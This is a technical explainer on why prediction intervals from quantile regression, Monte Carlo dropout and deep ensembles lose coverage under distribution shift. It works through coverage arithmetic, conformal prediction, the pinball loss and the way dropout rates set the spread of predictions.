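# Why neural prediction intervals miss more often after the data change: quantile regression, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles

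## What does a prediction interval promise, and how does a change in the data break it?

Regression is the task of predicting a number from other data, such as the strength of a concrete mix from its recipe and age, or the output of a power plant from the weather. Neural networks do this well, but an ordinary network returns a single number with no estimate of how far off it may be. A prediction interval is a range, with lower and upper bounds computed for each input, that should contain the true value with a stated probability. That probability is the nominal level, written 1 − α. At a nominal level of 95%, α is 0.05, and one true value in twenty may fall outside the interval.

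Anyone with enough test data can check this promise by counting how often the true value lies inside the interval. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, define coverage as the share of test examples for which it does. Coverage below the nominal level is called undercoverage. It is more dangerous than coverage above that level, because a user who has planned for one value in twenty to fall outside the interval may find that one in two does.

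Coverage means little without interval width, because an interval that always spans every possible value has perfect coverage. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) make this point in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, and so they also measure width, the average distance between the two bounds. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested a Gaussian process (a statistical model whose intervals widen away from its training data) on ship turbines running faster than any in the training set. With one choice of settings, it covered every test point, but its intervals were twice as wide as the entire range of the target.

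An interval has to allow for two sources of error. Noise (aleatoric) uncertainty is the spread in the output that remains even when the input is known. For example, two specimens of the same concrete, at the same age, break under different loads. Model (epistemic) uncertainty is uncertainty about the fitted function, which more data would reduce. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the border between the two depends on the modeller's choices, since the same variability can count as either one under a different class of model or set of inputs. If a model of a power plant lacks a humidity reading, the effect of humidity looks like noise, but the model can learn that effect once the reading is added. On unfamiliar data, mainly model uncertainty should grow, because the fitted function rests on little or no evidence there.

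### Coverage on average and coverage for a given input

A 95% guarantee nearly always refers to marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all inputs. Suppose cool hours make up 80% of a power plant's operation and hot hours 20%, and an interval rule covers 97.5% of the cool hours and 85% of the hot ones. Its average coverage is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 85% = 95%, exactly the nominal level, but an operator who needs it during heatwaves gets a 15% miss rate, three times the advertised 5%. Conditional coverage, a stronger property, would rule this out by requiring 95% coverage at every input.

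No method can guarantee conditional coverage without further assumptions. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that if a method guarantees conditional coverage for every possible data distribution, and the inputs vary continuously, then at each input it must return an interval of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the true relation might contain a spike at one particular input, so rare that a training set will almost never include it. The training data then look the same with or without the spike, but the guarantee has to hold in both cases, so the interval has to allow for a spike of any height at any input. A method can still guarantee coverage for a modest number of known groups if each group is calibrated separately. Where a method offers no such guarantee, researchers can at least report the coverage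 of the worst-covered subgroup, as Lawal and colleagues do.

The distinction matters because average coverage depends on the mix of operating conditions. If hot hours rise from 20% to 80% of operation while the plant, the model and the interval rule stay the same, coverage becomes 0.2 × 97.5% + 0.8 × 85% = 87.5%. Conditional coverage at every input would have prevented this drop, whatever the new mix.

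### Kinds of change

Source data are the data used to train and calibrate a model, and target data are the data it is later used on. A distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the two. What a method could do about a shift depends a good deal on the kind of shift.

In a covariate shift, such as the plant having more hot hours, the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between input and output does not. Lawal and colleagues created such a shift by randomly splitting the hours in real power-plant records into source and target sets, with hotter hours more likely to be assigned to the target. Both sets span the full range of temperatures. Because the assignment depended only on temperature, which is one of the model's inputs, the relation between weather and output could not differ between the sets.

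A conditional shift changes the relation between inputs and target, even if the inputs look the same. The same benchmark includes a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian city road, with a model that converts its readings into carbon monoxide concentrations. The model was trained on data up to December 2004 and then used through the winter. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range, so a range check would have given little warning. But winter conditions and the ageing of the sensor had changed the carbon monoxide concentration that a given reading corresponded to.

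Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the range of the source data. A model extrapolates if it is trained on concrete up to 28 days old and then predicts the strength of older concrete. Nobody has observed its errors in that region, so no method that relies on source data alone can guarantee coverage there.

Drift over time describes when the distribution changes, and it can involve any of the changes above. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) separates abrupt breaks, gradual drift and seasonal patterns. Its example of a break is a forecast of daily visitors to a website, calibrated on January to November. On 1 December a viral video permanently triples the traffic. Every forecast is now far too low, and the typical error measured before December no longer indicates how large the errors will be.

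### The arithmetic of failure

In the simplest case, a model's errors on source data follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so an interval of ±1.96σ around each prediction covers 95% of true values. The errors then change, but the interval stays the same.

| Change in the errors | Coverage of ±1.96σ | Half-width needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 1.96σ |
| Mean moves by σ | 83% | 2.65σ |
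| Mean moves by 2σ | 48% | 3.64σ |
| Noise doubles | 67% | 3.92σ |

When the mean moves up by one σ, the upper bound lies 0.96σ above the new centre and the lower bound 2.96σ below it. A normal distribution has about 83% of its mass between those points. When the mean moves up by two σ, the upper bound sits just under the new centre, so slightly more than half of the true values exceed it. When the standard deviation of the noise doubles instead, the interval is still centred correctly, but each bound is only 0.98 new standard deviations from the centre, so 67% of the true values fall inside.

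As the shift grows, coverage falls slowly at first and then faster. A bias of half a σ lowers coverage by only three percentage points. A bias of one σ lowers it by 12, and a second σ lowers it by another 35. A mild shift can therefore pass almost unnoticed in a test of coverage, while a somewhat larger one of the same kind can make the interval useless.

The loss of coverage depends on the size of the bias relative to σ, which is small when the model is accurate. A bias of two megapascals lowers coverage to 83% for a model with σ = 2 and to 48% for a model with σ = 1. If both models have the same absolute bias, the one that is more accurate on the source data therefore loses more coverage.

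A change in the data does not always lower coverage. If the noise halves, the old interval covers practically every outcome but is too wide. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) write in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that when variance drifts over time, coverage tends to fall below the target level if variance rises and exceed it if variance falls, and that without further assumptions nobody can tell in advance which to expect.

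### A limit on the loss

There is a general bound that does not need normal errors. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q, which *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines in the standard way as

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where the supremum runs over all events A. In words, one looks for the event on whose probability the two distributions disagree most, and takes the size of that disagreement. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

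Now fix an interval rule before any target data arrive. "The true value lies inside its interval" is then one particular event. Its probabilities under the source distribution P and the target distribution Q cannot differ by more than the largest difference over all events, so

coverage on target data ≥ coverage on source data − TV(P, Q).

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) derives the same limit for intervals calibrated on source data. In the normal example, the distance is 0.38 for a move of one σ, and coverage fell by 0.12. For a move of two σ the distance is 0.68 and coverage fell by 0.47, and for doubled noise the distance is 0.32 and coverage fell by 0.28. The bound holds in all three cases, but for the one-σ move it is about three times the actual loss.

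The bound also has limited practical use. Correia and Louizos note that estimating the distance from samples is impractical without knowing the underlying densities. Under extrapolation, the source and target inputs do not overlap at all, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows coverage as low as zero.

The condition "fixed before any target data arrive" also matters. If the calibration data drift, each point has its own distribution, and there is no single source distribution P. For independent points, Barber and colleagues show that standard conformal methods, which set the width from past errors, lose coverage of at most twice the average total variation distance between the calibration points and the new one. They also tighten the bound by comparing the distributions of the errors instead of the raw data, so a change in an input that the model ignores does not increase the bound. In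 the one-σ example, using absolute errors reduces the distance from 0.38 to 0.21.

*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) instead uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves, which is often much smaller than total variation. In one of its examples, the total variation bound gives no usable guarantee, but the newer bound still supports an interval with 90% coverage in large samples.

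None of these bounds shows how to keep the coverage. An interval centred on the prediction contains the true value exactly when the absolute error is no larger than half the interval's width. Coverage of 95% on target data therefore requires 95% of the new errors to fit inside their half-widths. If the errors grow, the half-widths of intervals that were only just wide enough must grow by about as much, at the inputs where the errors grew.

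Across 77 combinations of method and dataset, Lawal and colleagues found that coverage fell more where prediction error grew more between the source and target data, with a rank correlation of 0.74. If the intervals had generally widened in step with the errors, this correlation would have been weak.

### Where three neural methods get their width

Quantile regression trains a network to output chosen quantiles of the target directly. The predicted 5th and 95th percentiles, for instance, bound a 90% interval. The interval's width reflects the noise in the training data and has no separate term for model uncertainty.

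Monte Carlo dropout runs one trained network many times, switching off random units each time, and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of model uncertainty. In the usual version for regression, the network also outputs a noise variance on each run, and the method adds the average of these variances to the variance of the predictions.

A deep ensemble combines several networks, often five, trained from different random starting weights. Its total variance is the variance between their predictions plus their average noise variance, and its 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side of the mean prediction.

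Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles estimate the error on new data from the disagreement between their dropout runs or networks, together with noise estimates learned on source data. Suppose three networks predict 9, 10 and 11, each with a noise variance of 1. The variance between the predictions is 2/3, so the total variance is 1.67 and the 95% interval is 10 ± 2.53. If all three had predicted 10, the interval would be 10 ± 1.96, however wrong 10 might be, because the formula doesn't include the actual error on new data. A simpler ensemble interval that Dewolf and colleagues describe omits the noise term, so three networks that agreed exactly would give an interval of zero width.

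### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals from measured errors. It can be used with any model, neural or not. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows.

1. Divide the source data into two parts. Train the model on one and keep the other, of n points, for calibration.
2. Give each calibration point a score, a number that is larger the worse the model fits that point.
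3. Sort the scores and pick the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, let the interval contain every value whose score would be at most q.

The simplest score is the absolute residual, the distance between the prediction and the true value. With 19 calibration points and a nominal level of 90%, k = 0.9 × 20 = 18, so q is the 18th-smallest error, which is the second-largest. If the two largest errors are 3.8 and 5.2, q is 3.8, and a new prediction of 50 gets the interval 46.2 to 53.8. Every other prediction gets the same ±3.8, even where the noise is larger or smaller.

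Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, introduced a score that avoids the constant width. In their method, CQR, the model first produces a band between two estimated quantiles. The score is the true value's distance from the nearest bound, counted as positive outside the band and negative inside it. For a band from 40 to 60, a true value of 63 scores 3 and a true value of 55 scores −5. Calibration then moves both bounds outward by q. If q is 2, the band becomes 38 to 62. If the original bands were too wide and q is −1.5, the band shrinks to 41.5 to 58.5.

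On simulated data with uneven noise, both scores gave about 91% coverage at a nominal 90%, but the average width was 2.91 with absolute residuals and 1.99 with CQR. The width of a CQR interval varies with the input, but only through the quantile model, because the correction q is the same for every input.

The guarantee behind both versions depends on the data points being exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. If the 19 calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking (ignoring ties). It is therefore among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20, which is the promised 90%. This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model, so a poor model gets the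 same coverage, but with wide intervals.

The 90% is again an average, now over possible calibration sets as well as inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent draws, the coverage from a single calibration set of n points varies around the nominal level 1 − α with a variance of about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). At a 90% level, the standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration points and about one point with 1,000. A benchmark result of 89% after calibrating on 1,000 points is therefore consistent with a valid 90% interval.

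Exchangeability can fail without any obvious change in the world. Lawal and colleagues predicted the remaining life of turbofan engines from repeated measurements of each engine. When they calibrated on whole engines that the model had not trained on, nominal 95% split conformal intervals covered 96% of measurements from new engines. When they calibrated on randomly chosen rows, most of which came from engines in the training data, coverage fell to 90%. Rows from engines the model had trained on are easier to predict, so the calibration errors were too small.

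Dependence over time can also make intervals miss more often. After a long mild spell, a temperature forecast has a calibration set full of small errors. Hot days tend to come in runs, so the intervals may then be too narrow for several days in a row. Stocker and colleagues judge this a lesser problem than distribution shift, which causes the serious losses of coverage. Split conformal prediction stays close to its nominal coverage when a series has a stable distribution and its dependence on past values fades quickly.

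The ranking argument no longer applies under shift, and calibration corrects the width only for past errors. For the normal errors with standard deviation σ, a large calibration set would put q at about 1.96σ for a 95% level, which gives the same interval as in the table above. If the mean later moved by one σ, coverage would still fall to 83%.

*SteelAgent* (2026), a study of steel strength prediction, applied 90% CQR intervals to a quantile model built from decision trees. When an entire data source was held out for testing, coverage fell 52.4 percentage points short of the target, to about 38%. If errors are normal, a 90% interval would lose this much coverage if the mean moved by about two standard deviations or the noise grew more than threefold. Bias calls for a better prediction and larger noise for a wider interval, but the coverage figure alone isn't enough to tell which occurred.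 Other conformal methods try to work without exchangeability, either by giving more weight to calibration points that resemble the target data (weighted conformal prediction) or by adjusting the interval after each observed hit or miss (adaptive conformal inference).

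## Why do quantile regression intervals miss too often?

Quantile regression intervals have coverage below their nominal level for two reasons. First, bounds fitted to limited data miss too often even on new data from the same distribution. Second, the intervals can miss far more often on data unlike the training data, because nothing in training makes them widen there. More data from the training distribution reduces the first problem but may not reduce the second.

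### The pinball loss

The τ-quantile of an output is the value that the output stays at or below with probability τ, so the 95th percentile is the 0.95-quantile. To learn a quantile, a network minimises the pinball loss, which penalises errors in the two directions at different rates. For a true value y and a predicted quantile q, the loss is

- τ(y − q) if y is above q,
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is at or below q.

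At τ = 0.95, a prediction one unit too low costs 0.95 and a prediction one unit too high costs 0.05.

To see why the minimum lies at the wanted quantile, let F(q) be the probability that y is at most q, and raise q by a small amount δ. With probability F(q) the prediction was already high enough, so the loss grows by (1 − τ)δ. With probability 1 − F(q) it was too low, and the loss shrinks by τδ. The expected change is

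(1 − τ)F(q)δ − τ(1 − F(q))δ = (F(q) − τ)δ.

Raising q reduces the expected loss while F(q) is below τ and increases it once F(q) is above τ, so the loss is smallest where F(q) = τ. This holds whatever the shape of the noise.

A network forms an interval with two outputs, one for each bound, and trains on the sum of their pinball losses. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) uses more quantile levels, averages their losses and takes two of the outputs as the bounds. The interval widens with the noise and can extend further above the median than below it.

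### The shortfall before any shift

The calculation above concerns the expected loss over the whole distribution. Training minimises the average loss over n examples, and the fitted bound follows the accidents of those examples to some extent. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, worked out what this does to coverage in a setting that ought to favour quantile regression. The output is a linear function of d normally distributed inputs plus independent noise, and the learned bound is also linear, w·x + b, so the model can represent the true quantile exactly. They prove that when n and d are both large and d/n is small, a learned upper τ-quantile has coverage of about

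τ − (τ − 1/2) · d/n.

With τ = 0.9 and ten training examples per input variable, d/n = 0.1. The loss of coverage is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the bound covers about 86% of new values instead of 90%. To first order in d/n, the loss does not depend on the shape of the noise. The effect does not appear in classical theory because that theory holds d fixed while n grows, which sends d/n to zero.

Simulations are consistent with the theorem. In *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) fitted 0.9-quantiles to 300 examples from a model of this kind. The bias was visible with 15 or 30 inputs. With 90 inputs, the miss rate was more than twice the intended 10%, and the formula gives 22%.

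The main cause is error in the coefficients w. Suppose the intercept b is exactly right and the inputs are distributed symmetrically. The error in w then makes the bound too high at some inputs and too low at others, equally often and by equal amounts. Lowering the bound reduces coverage more than raising it by the same amount increases it, because the noise is denser on the side nearer the centre. With standard normal noise, for example, the true 0.9-quantile lies 1.28 above the centre. A bound that is 0.5 too high covers 96.3% of values, and one that is 0.5 too low covers 78.3%, so average coverage is 87.3% instead of 90%.

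Bai and colleagues prove this for quantile levels above 3/4, small coefficient errors and noise whose distribution is symmetric with a single peak. The noise level can vary with the input. The loss in coverage is at least proportional to the squared size of the coefficient error. Intercept error can raise or lower coverage, depending on the noise. If the noise is normal, their formulas attribute about 3.3 of the four percentage points lost in the 86% example to coefficient error and the other 0.7 to intercept error.

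When the inputs sufficiently outnumber the examples, the linear function can pass through every training value, which brings the pinball loss to zero at any τ. For symmetric noise, Bai and colleagues prove that gradient descent started from zero leads to the smallest set of coefficients that fits every value. They also prove that about half of new values fall below the resulting function, whether the user asked for the 0.8-quantile or the 0.95-quantile. A lower bound trained in the same way would be the same function, so the interval would have no width.

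All of these results concern one bound at a time. They hold for lower quantiles by symmetry, but for two-sided intervals Bai and colleagues only say that they expect something similar. If the bounds do not cross, the misses above and below add up, and the formula gives a coverage of about (1 − α)(1 − d/n). A 90% interval at d/n = 0.1 would cover about 81%, more than twice the loss for the single 0.9-quantile. Gibbs and colleagues found the bias in two-sided 90% intervals on real data. They fitted linear quantile models to the crime rates of 400 communities and the share counts of 200 news articles, and undercoverage grew as they added inputs.

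### Neural networks on real data

There is no matching theorem for networks, but Bai and colleagues measured the coverage of learned 0.9-quantiles on six public datasets, averaging over eight random splits. Each network had two hidden layers, either 64 or 512 units wide. They also tested a version of the wide network in which they froze the hidden layers and trained only the final layer. The three medical datasets come from successive panels of an American survey of health spending. Coverage is in percent.

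| Dataset | Inputs | Training examples | Linear | Width 64 | Width 512 | Width 512, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community crime | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
| Bike sharing | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Student achievement | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Medical spending 19 | 139 | 12,628 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 89.0 |
| Medical spending 20 | 139 | 14,032 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 89.6 |
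| Medical spending 21 | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 89.2 |

The training and test data in each row come from the same random split, so no shift is involved. The wider network covers less than the narrower one on every dataset, and freezing its hidden layers brings coverage back to within about two percentage points of 90%, so the low coverage probably comes from the network's flexibility during training. On the crime data, the wider network's upper bound at τ = 0.95 covered 74.4% of the true values. If a matching lower bound missed equally often, the 90% interval would contain about half of them.

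The linear formula gives the right direction of the bias for networks, but the size of the bias can't be calculated by putting a network's parameter count into the formula. The wide network has roughly 315,000 parameters on the crime data and 273,000 on the bike data, far more than the number of examples in either, yet it loses 27 points of coverage on the crime data and only two on the bike data. The frozen network on the crime data has 512 features and 1,599 examples, for which the formula would give 77% coverage, but it covered 88%.

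### Correcting the fit with source data

If the formula held exactly, training at a higher level would give the desired coverage. At d/n = 0.1, a bound trained as a 0.944-quantile would cover 90%. Gibbs and colleagues instead choose the level from the data. They estimate coverage by leaving out each example in turn and checking whether a bound fitted to the rest covers it. They also derive a shortcut that gets all n results from a single fit.

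Changing the level restored coverage up to a d/n of about 0.1. Beyond that, even a level close to 1 left the bound too low. Adding a constant to the bound also failed once d/n reached 0.3. Both corrections worked after Gibbs and colleagues added ridge regularisation, a penalty on the squared coefficients that limits how closely the fit can follow individual examples. Regularisation without a change of level could also restore coverage, but usually only with a penalty strong enough to make the coefficients less accurate.

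Of the methods that reached 90% coverage on the crime and news data, the regularised versions had the shortest intervals. CQR also reached 90%, but it had to hold back a quarter of the data for calibration. All of these corrections are for linear models, and they estimate coverage on source data, so they address overfitting but not shift.

### Outside the training data

The pinball loss is a sum over training examples, so it does not directly constrain the bounds where there are no examples. Two networks that agree on every training input have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Even a perfect fit to unlimited source data would recover only the spread of the noise at inputs that the source data contain.

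The linear example shows how this lowers coverage. Suppose d/n is still 0.1, the noise is normal, the learned quantile is 0.9, and a covariate shift makes the target inputs twice as spread out as the source inputs. The same coefficient error now multiplies larger inputs, so the bound is typically twice as far from where it should be. The intercept, which holds the safety margin, does not change. By Bai and colleagues' formulas, coverage drops from about 86% to 80%, and to 74% if the inputs are three times as spread out. A bound with the true coefficients would cover 90% in all three cases, so the whole shortfall comes from model uncertainty that the bound leaves out.

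Quantile regression intervals can stay narrow even at inputs within the range of the source data. In a small demonstration, *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* (2025) compares a quantile model with a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution over its weights, on data that are sparse in the middle. The quantile model's 90% intervals stay narrow in the sparse region.

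Beyond the edge of the training data, the shape of the band depends on the network's architecture. Networks commonly use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the network's output is made of linear pieces. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes how the training data determine where these pieces join, so that the outermost piece, with no data beyond it, continues indefinitely. One of its examples fits x² on inputs from −3 to 3. If the last piece has a slope of about 6, the network predicts roughly 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. More training data between −3 and 3 would improve the fit there without adding a bend beyond 3.

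Both bounds of a ReLU quantile network continue in this way, so the width also follows a straight line far enough out in any direction. It may grow, stay constant or shrink, depending on the slopes of the two bounds at the edge of the data. In the x² example, if the noise had a standard deviation of 1 and the band kept its width, a 90% interval at x = 6 would run from about 25.4 to 28.6, far below the true mean of 36. A band might by chance widen enough to do better.

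A test on simulated artery tissue shows a milder version of the failure. Bahmani (2026), in *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling*, trained networks to predict quantiles of the stress at a given strain, then tested them at strains beyond the largest in training. He built physical constraints into the networks, including one that prevents certain stress components from falling as strain rises. The predictions followed the true response well at somewhat higher strains, but at very large strains the band became narrower than the actual spread between samples, which keeps growing with strain. The network underestimated the noise itself, apart from any uncertainty about the function. The conformal correction was negligible for one of the two stress components because the band had been nearly right on the calibration data.

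*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) attributes such failures to neural networks making almost no assumptions about how the data arise. This helps between training points, but a prediction far outside them requires an assumption about how the function continues. Bahmani's constraints are such an assumption, and they seem to have kept the centre of the band roughly correct for longer than its width.

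Regularisation is a weaker assumption. A penalty on large weights can flatten the last linear piece, which helps if the true function levels off and hurts if it keeps rising. The right penalty cannot be determined from source data. Lawal and colleagues tuned the penalty along with other settings. Their quantile network's nominal 95% intervals covered 90% of source points and 46% of points under the most severe shifts. Across the eight methods they tuned, gains on source validation data had almost no correlation (0.04) with gains under those shifts.

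Some methods use quantile regression only for the noise and measure model uncertainty separately. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, train a varied set of extra functions to return zero on every training example, so that a value far from zero marks an unfamiliar input. *CLEAR* (2025), another such method, averages the quantiles of several quantile networks for stability, but this doesn't widen the interval when the networks disagree. If three networks predict 6 to 10, 8 to 12 and 10 to 14, the average interval is 8 to 12, the same width as each of them.

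### Crossing bounds

A quantile network can also place its lower bound above its upper one, which leaves the interval empty, so it misses every true value. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) reports that fitting each quantile separately can leave more than 80% of observations with at least one neighbouring pair of quantiles out of order. That figure covers many closely spaced quantiles. The two bounds of a 90% interval are further apart and should cross less often on source data. Outside the range of that data, linear extrapolation makes crossing easy. If a band is 4 units wide at the edge of the data and its lower bound rises 0.2 faster than its upper bound per unit of input, the two meet 20 units further out.

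The simplest way to fix crossed quantiles is to sort the outputs, as Lawal and colleagues did. Sorting gives an empty interval some width, but that width has no particular relation to the error. *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) adds a penalty to the loss whenever a quantile exceeds the next one up. The penalty acts only on training inputs, so quantiles can still cross on other inputs. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (2025) builds the ordering into the network, and on simulated data this removed the crossings that appeared in an unconstrained network. Even when the order is guaranteed, the interval can still be much too narrow.

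## Why does the spread of Monte Carlo dropout not track the real error?

Quantile regression has no term for model uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout adds one using a single network, with no change to training if that network already uses dropout. But the size of the term depends largely on the share of units switched off and on how strongly the units respond to an input, neither of which measures the error on new data.

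### The procedure

Dropout began as a way to limit overfitting. During training, each unit is set to zero at random for each example, with probability p, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one unit. Normally every unit is switched back on for predictions, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on. They train the network with dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), then run it many times on each new input. The mean of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance, plus a variance for the noise, sets the width of the interval. They used 1,000 runs for their plots, but ten gave a reasonable estimate.

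Monte Carlo dropout has a Bayesian justification. A Bayesian neural network updates a prior distribution over its weights to a posterior, which describes the weights that remain plausible given the data. If plausible weights give very different predictions for an input, model uncertainty there is high. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of realistic size. Gal and Ghahramani show that dropout training in effect searches a restricted family of distributions, those that randomly zero out columns of the weight matrices, for the one closest to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process (several Gaussian processes stacked in layers). On this reading, each run samples one plausible function. They do not show that the distribution found this way is a good approximation of the posterior.

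Gal and Ghahramani tested extrapolation on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the training period, the networks' predictions were wrong. With ReLU units the spread grew with distance from the data, but with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, it stayed bounded. They attribute this difference to the two kinds of unit corresponding to different Gaussian processes. So whether the interval keeps widening outside the data depends on the type of unit chosen before training.

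### Intervals with and without noise

When the network also predicts the noise, the total variance is the average predicted noise variance plus the variance of the predicted means. In Gal and Ghahramani's original version, the noise variance is a constant, 1/τ, and the user chooses τ or tunes it on held-out data.

Suppose four runs give means of 19, 20, 20 and 21, and noise variances of 3, 4, 4 and 5. The average noise variance is 4 and the variance of the means is 0.5, so the total variance is 4.5 and the 95% interval is 20 ± 4.2. Using only the variance of the means would give 20 ± 1.4.

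The narrower interval is a confidence interval, which is meant to contain the true function and not a new observation. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, compute confidence and prediction intervals separately, but other work blurs the difference. Gal and Ghahramani, for instance, shade two standard deviations of what they call model uncertainty in their carbon dioxide plots and describe the band as 95% confidence. Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2021), in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks*, insist that a valid prediction interval from dropout must include the noise, and they cite three earlier methods that add it. The spread alone is still useful for choosing which data to collect next. Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for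 Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty to find the most informative points.

The narrower version covers too few outcomes for a prediction interval, even when the data have not shifted. This would be true even if the errors were normal and dropout estimated the model uncertainty perfectly.

| Model uncertainty (standard deviation) | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval without noise |
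|---|---|
| Equal to the noise | 83% |
| Half the noise | 62% |
| A tenth of the noise | 15% |

If dropout intervals leave out the noise term, more training data lower their coverage, because model uncertainty shrinks while the noise stays the same. Very low coverage for dropout may therefore only mean that the intervals omit the noise term.

### What sets the size of the spread

Suppose the last hidden layer has 100 units and each contributes 0.1 to the output, which is therefore 10. Dropout switches each unit off with probability p. In the usual implementation it also divides the remaining contributions by 1 − p, which keeps the average output at 10. Each unit then contributes 0.1/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so its variance is 0.01 × p/(1 − p). Adding up 100 independent units gives

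dropout variance = p/(1 − p).

The standard deviation is 0.33 at a dropout rate of p = 0.1 and 1.0 at p = 0.5. The 95% range for model uncertainty therefore widens from ±0.65 to ±1.96, although the network and its prediction are the same. With the weights fixed, the formula does not depend on the number of training examples or on any error the network has made.

More generally, the variance from this layer is p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared contributions. If 10,000 units each contributed 0.001, the output would still be 10, but the standard deviation at p = 0.5 would be 0.1 instead of 1.0. The spread can therefore shrink just because the network is wider.

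*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports such a collapse in image classifiers. Model uncertainty from both dropout and ensembles nearly vanished in networks with very many parameters, sometimes even when there was little training data, which is when it should be largest. The arithmetic above may explain part of this for dropout, though classification differs from regression. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, gives nearly the opposite advice: larger models seem to give better uncertainty estimates, with more spread far from the data, but they need a higher dropout rate. In the example, a higher rate would not offset the extra width, because raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the variance by nine, while making the layer 100 times wider divides it by 100.

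Training can partly offset the effect of the dropout rate, because the weights adjust to it. Gal and Ghahramani's tanh networks began training with different spreads at dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 but ended with almost the same spread. This adjustment is limited because a network with a fixed rate can only reduce its spread by shrinking its weights, which it also needs to fit the data. In Calvo-Pardo and colleagues' simulations, dropout intervals had the right coverage only at particular rates, while their proposed ensemble method worked across a range of rates.

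### Does the spread shrink as data accumulate?

Model uncertainty should fall as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the spread from dropout can fail to do so. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty on the weights. If every example appears 1,000 times instead of once, the average loss does not change, so neither do the best weights or the spread. If a Bayesian calculation treated the copies as new measurements, its uncertainty would fall sharply. For a simple average, the standard deviation would fall by a factor of about 32. Osband and colleagues admit that their lemma is "somewhat contrived", but it isolates a real defect: the dropout rate does not depend on the data.

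The Bayesian reply is that the user should not hold these settings fixed. With a fixed prior, the theory requires weaker weight decay as the dataset grows, but weakening it is not enough on its own. *Deep Insights* solves linear regression exactly, with dropout applied to the weights. For a single input x with true slope a and a 10% dropout rate, its formulas give a standard deviation that settles at 0.3 × |ax| however many examples are added. If the dropout rate can also change, the best rate falls to zero as the data grow without limit, and the spread disappears as it should.

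Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, turned this into a practical method that learns the dropout rate during training. Gradient descent can't easily adjust the probability of an on–off switch, so they replaced the switch with a random value between 0 and 1 that is usually close to 0 or 1. They also added a term to the loss that pulls the rate towards 0.5. The pull is stronger in larger networks and weaker with more data.

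One test of learned dropout rates used a straight line, y = 2x + 8, with noise of standard deviation 1. The learned rates were near 0.5 with ten examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. *Deep Insights* describes a similar experiment in which the rates ended between 0.1 and 0.2. The standard deviation of the predictions shrank but was still above 0.5 with 10,000 examples, whereas an ordinary straight-line fit to that many points has a standard error of about 0.01. Here the mistake makes the interval too wide, which reduces precision but not coverage. It still shows that the spread can differ greatly from the actual uncertainty even when the dropout rate is learned.

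Learning the dropout rate can also go wrong. In another *Deep Insights* experiment, p = 0.5 scored better than no dropout on the training objective, although the network without dropout assigned higher probability to the test data. This happened at one noise level but not at two others, and it disappeared with a thousand times more data. Osband and colleagues object that Concrete Dropout has no guarantee of how fast it approaches exact Bayesian inference or how far from it the result may be.

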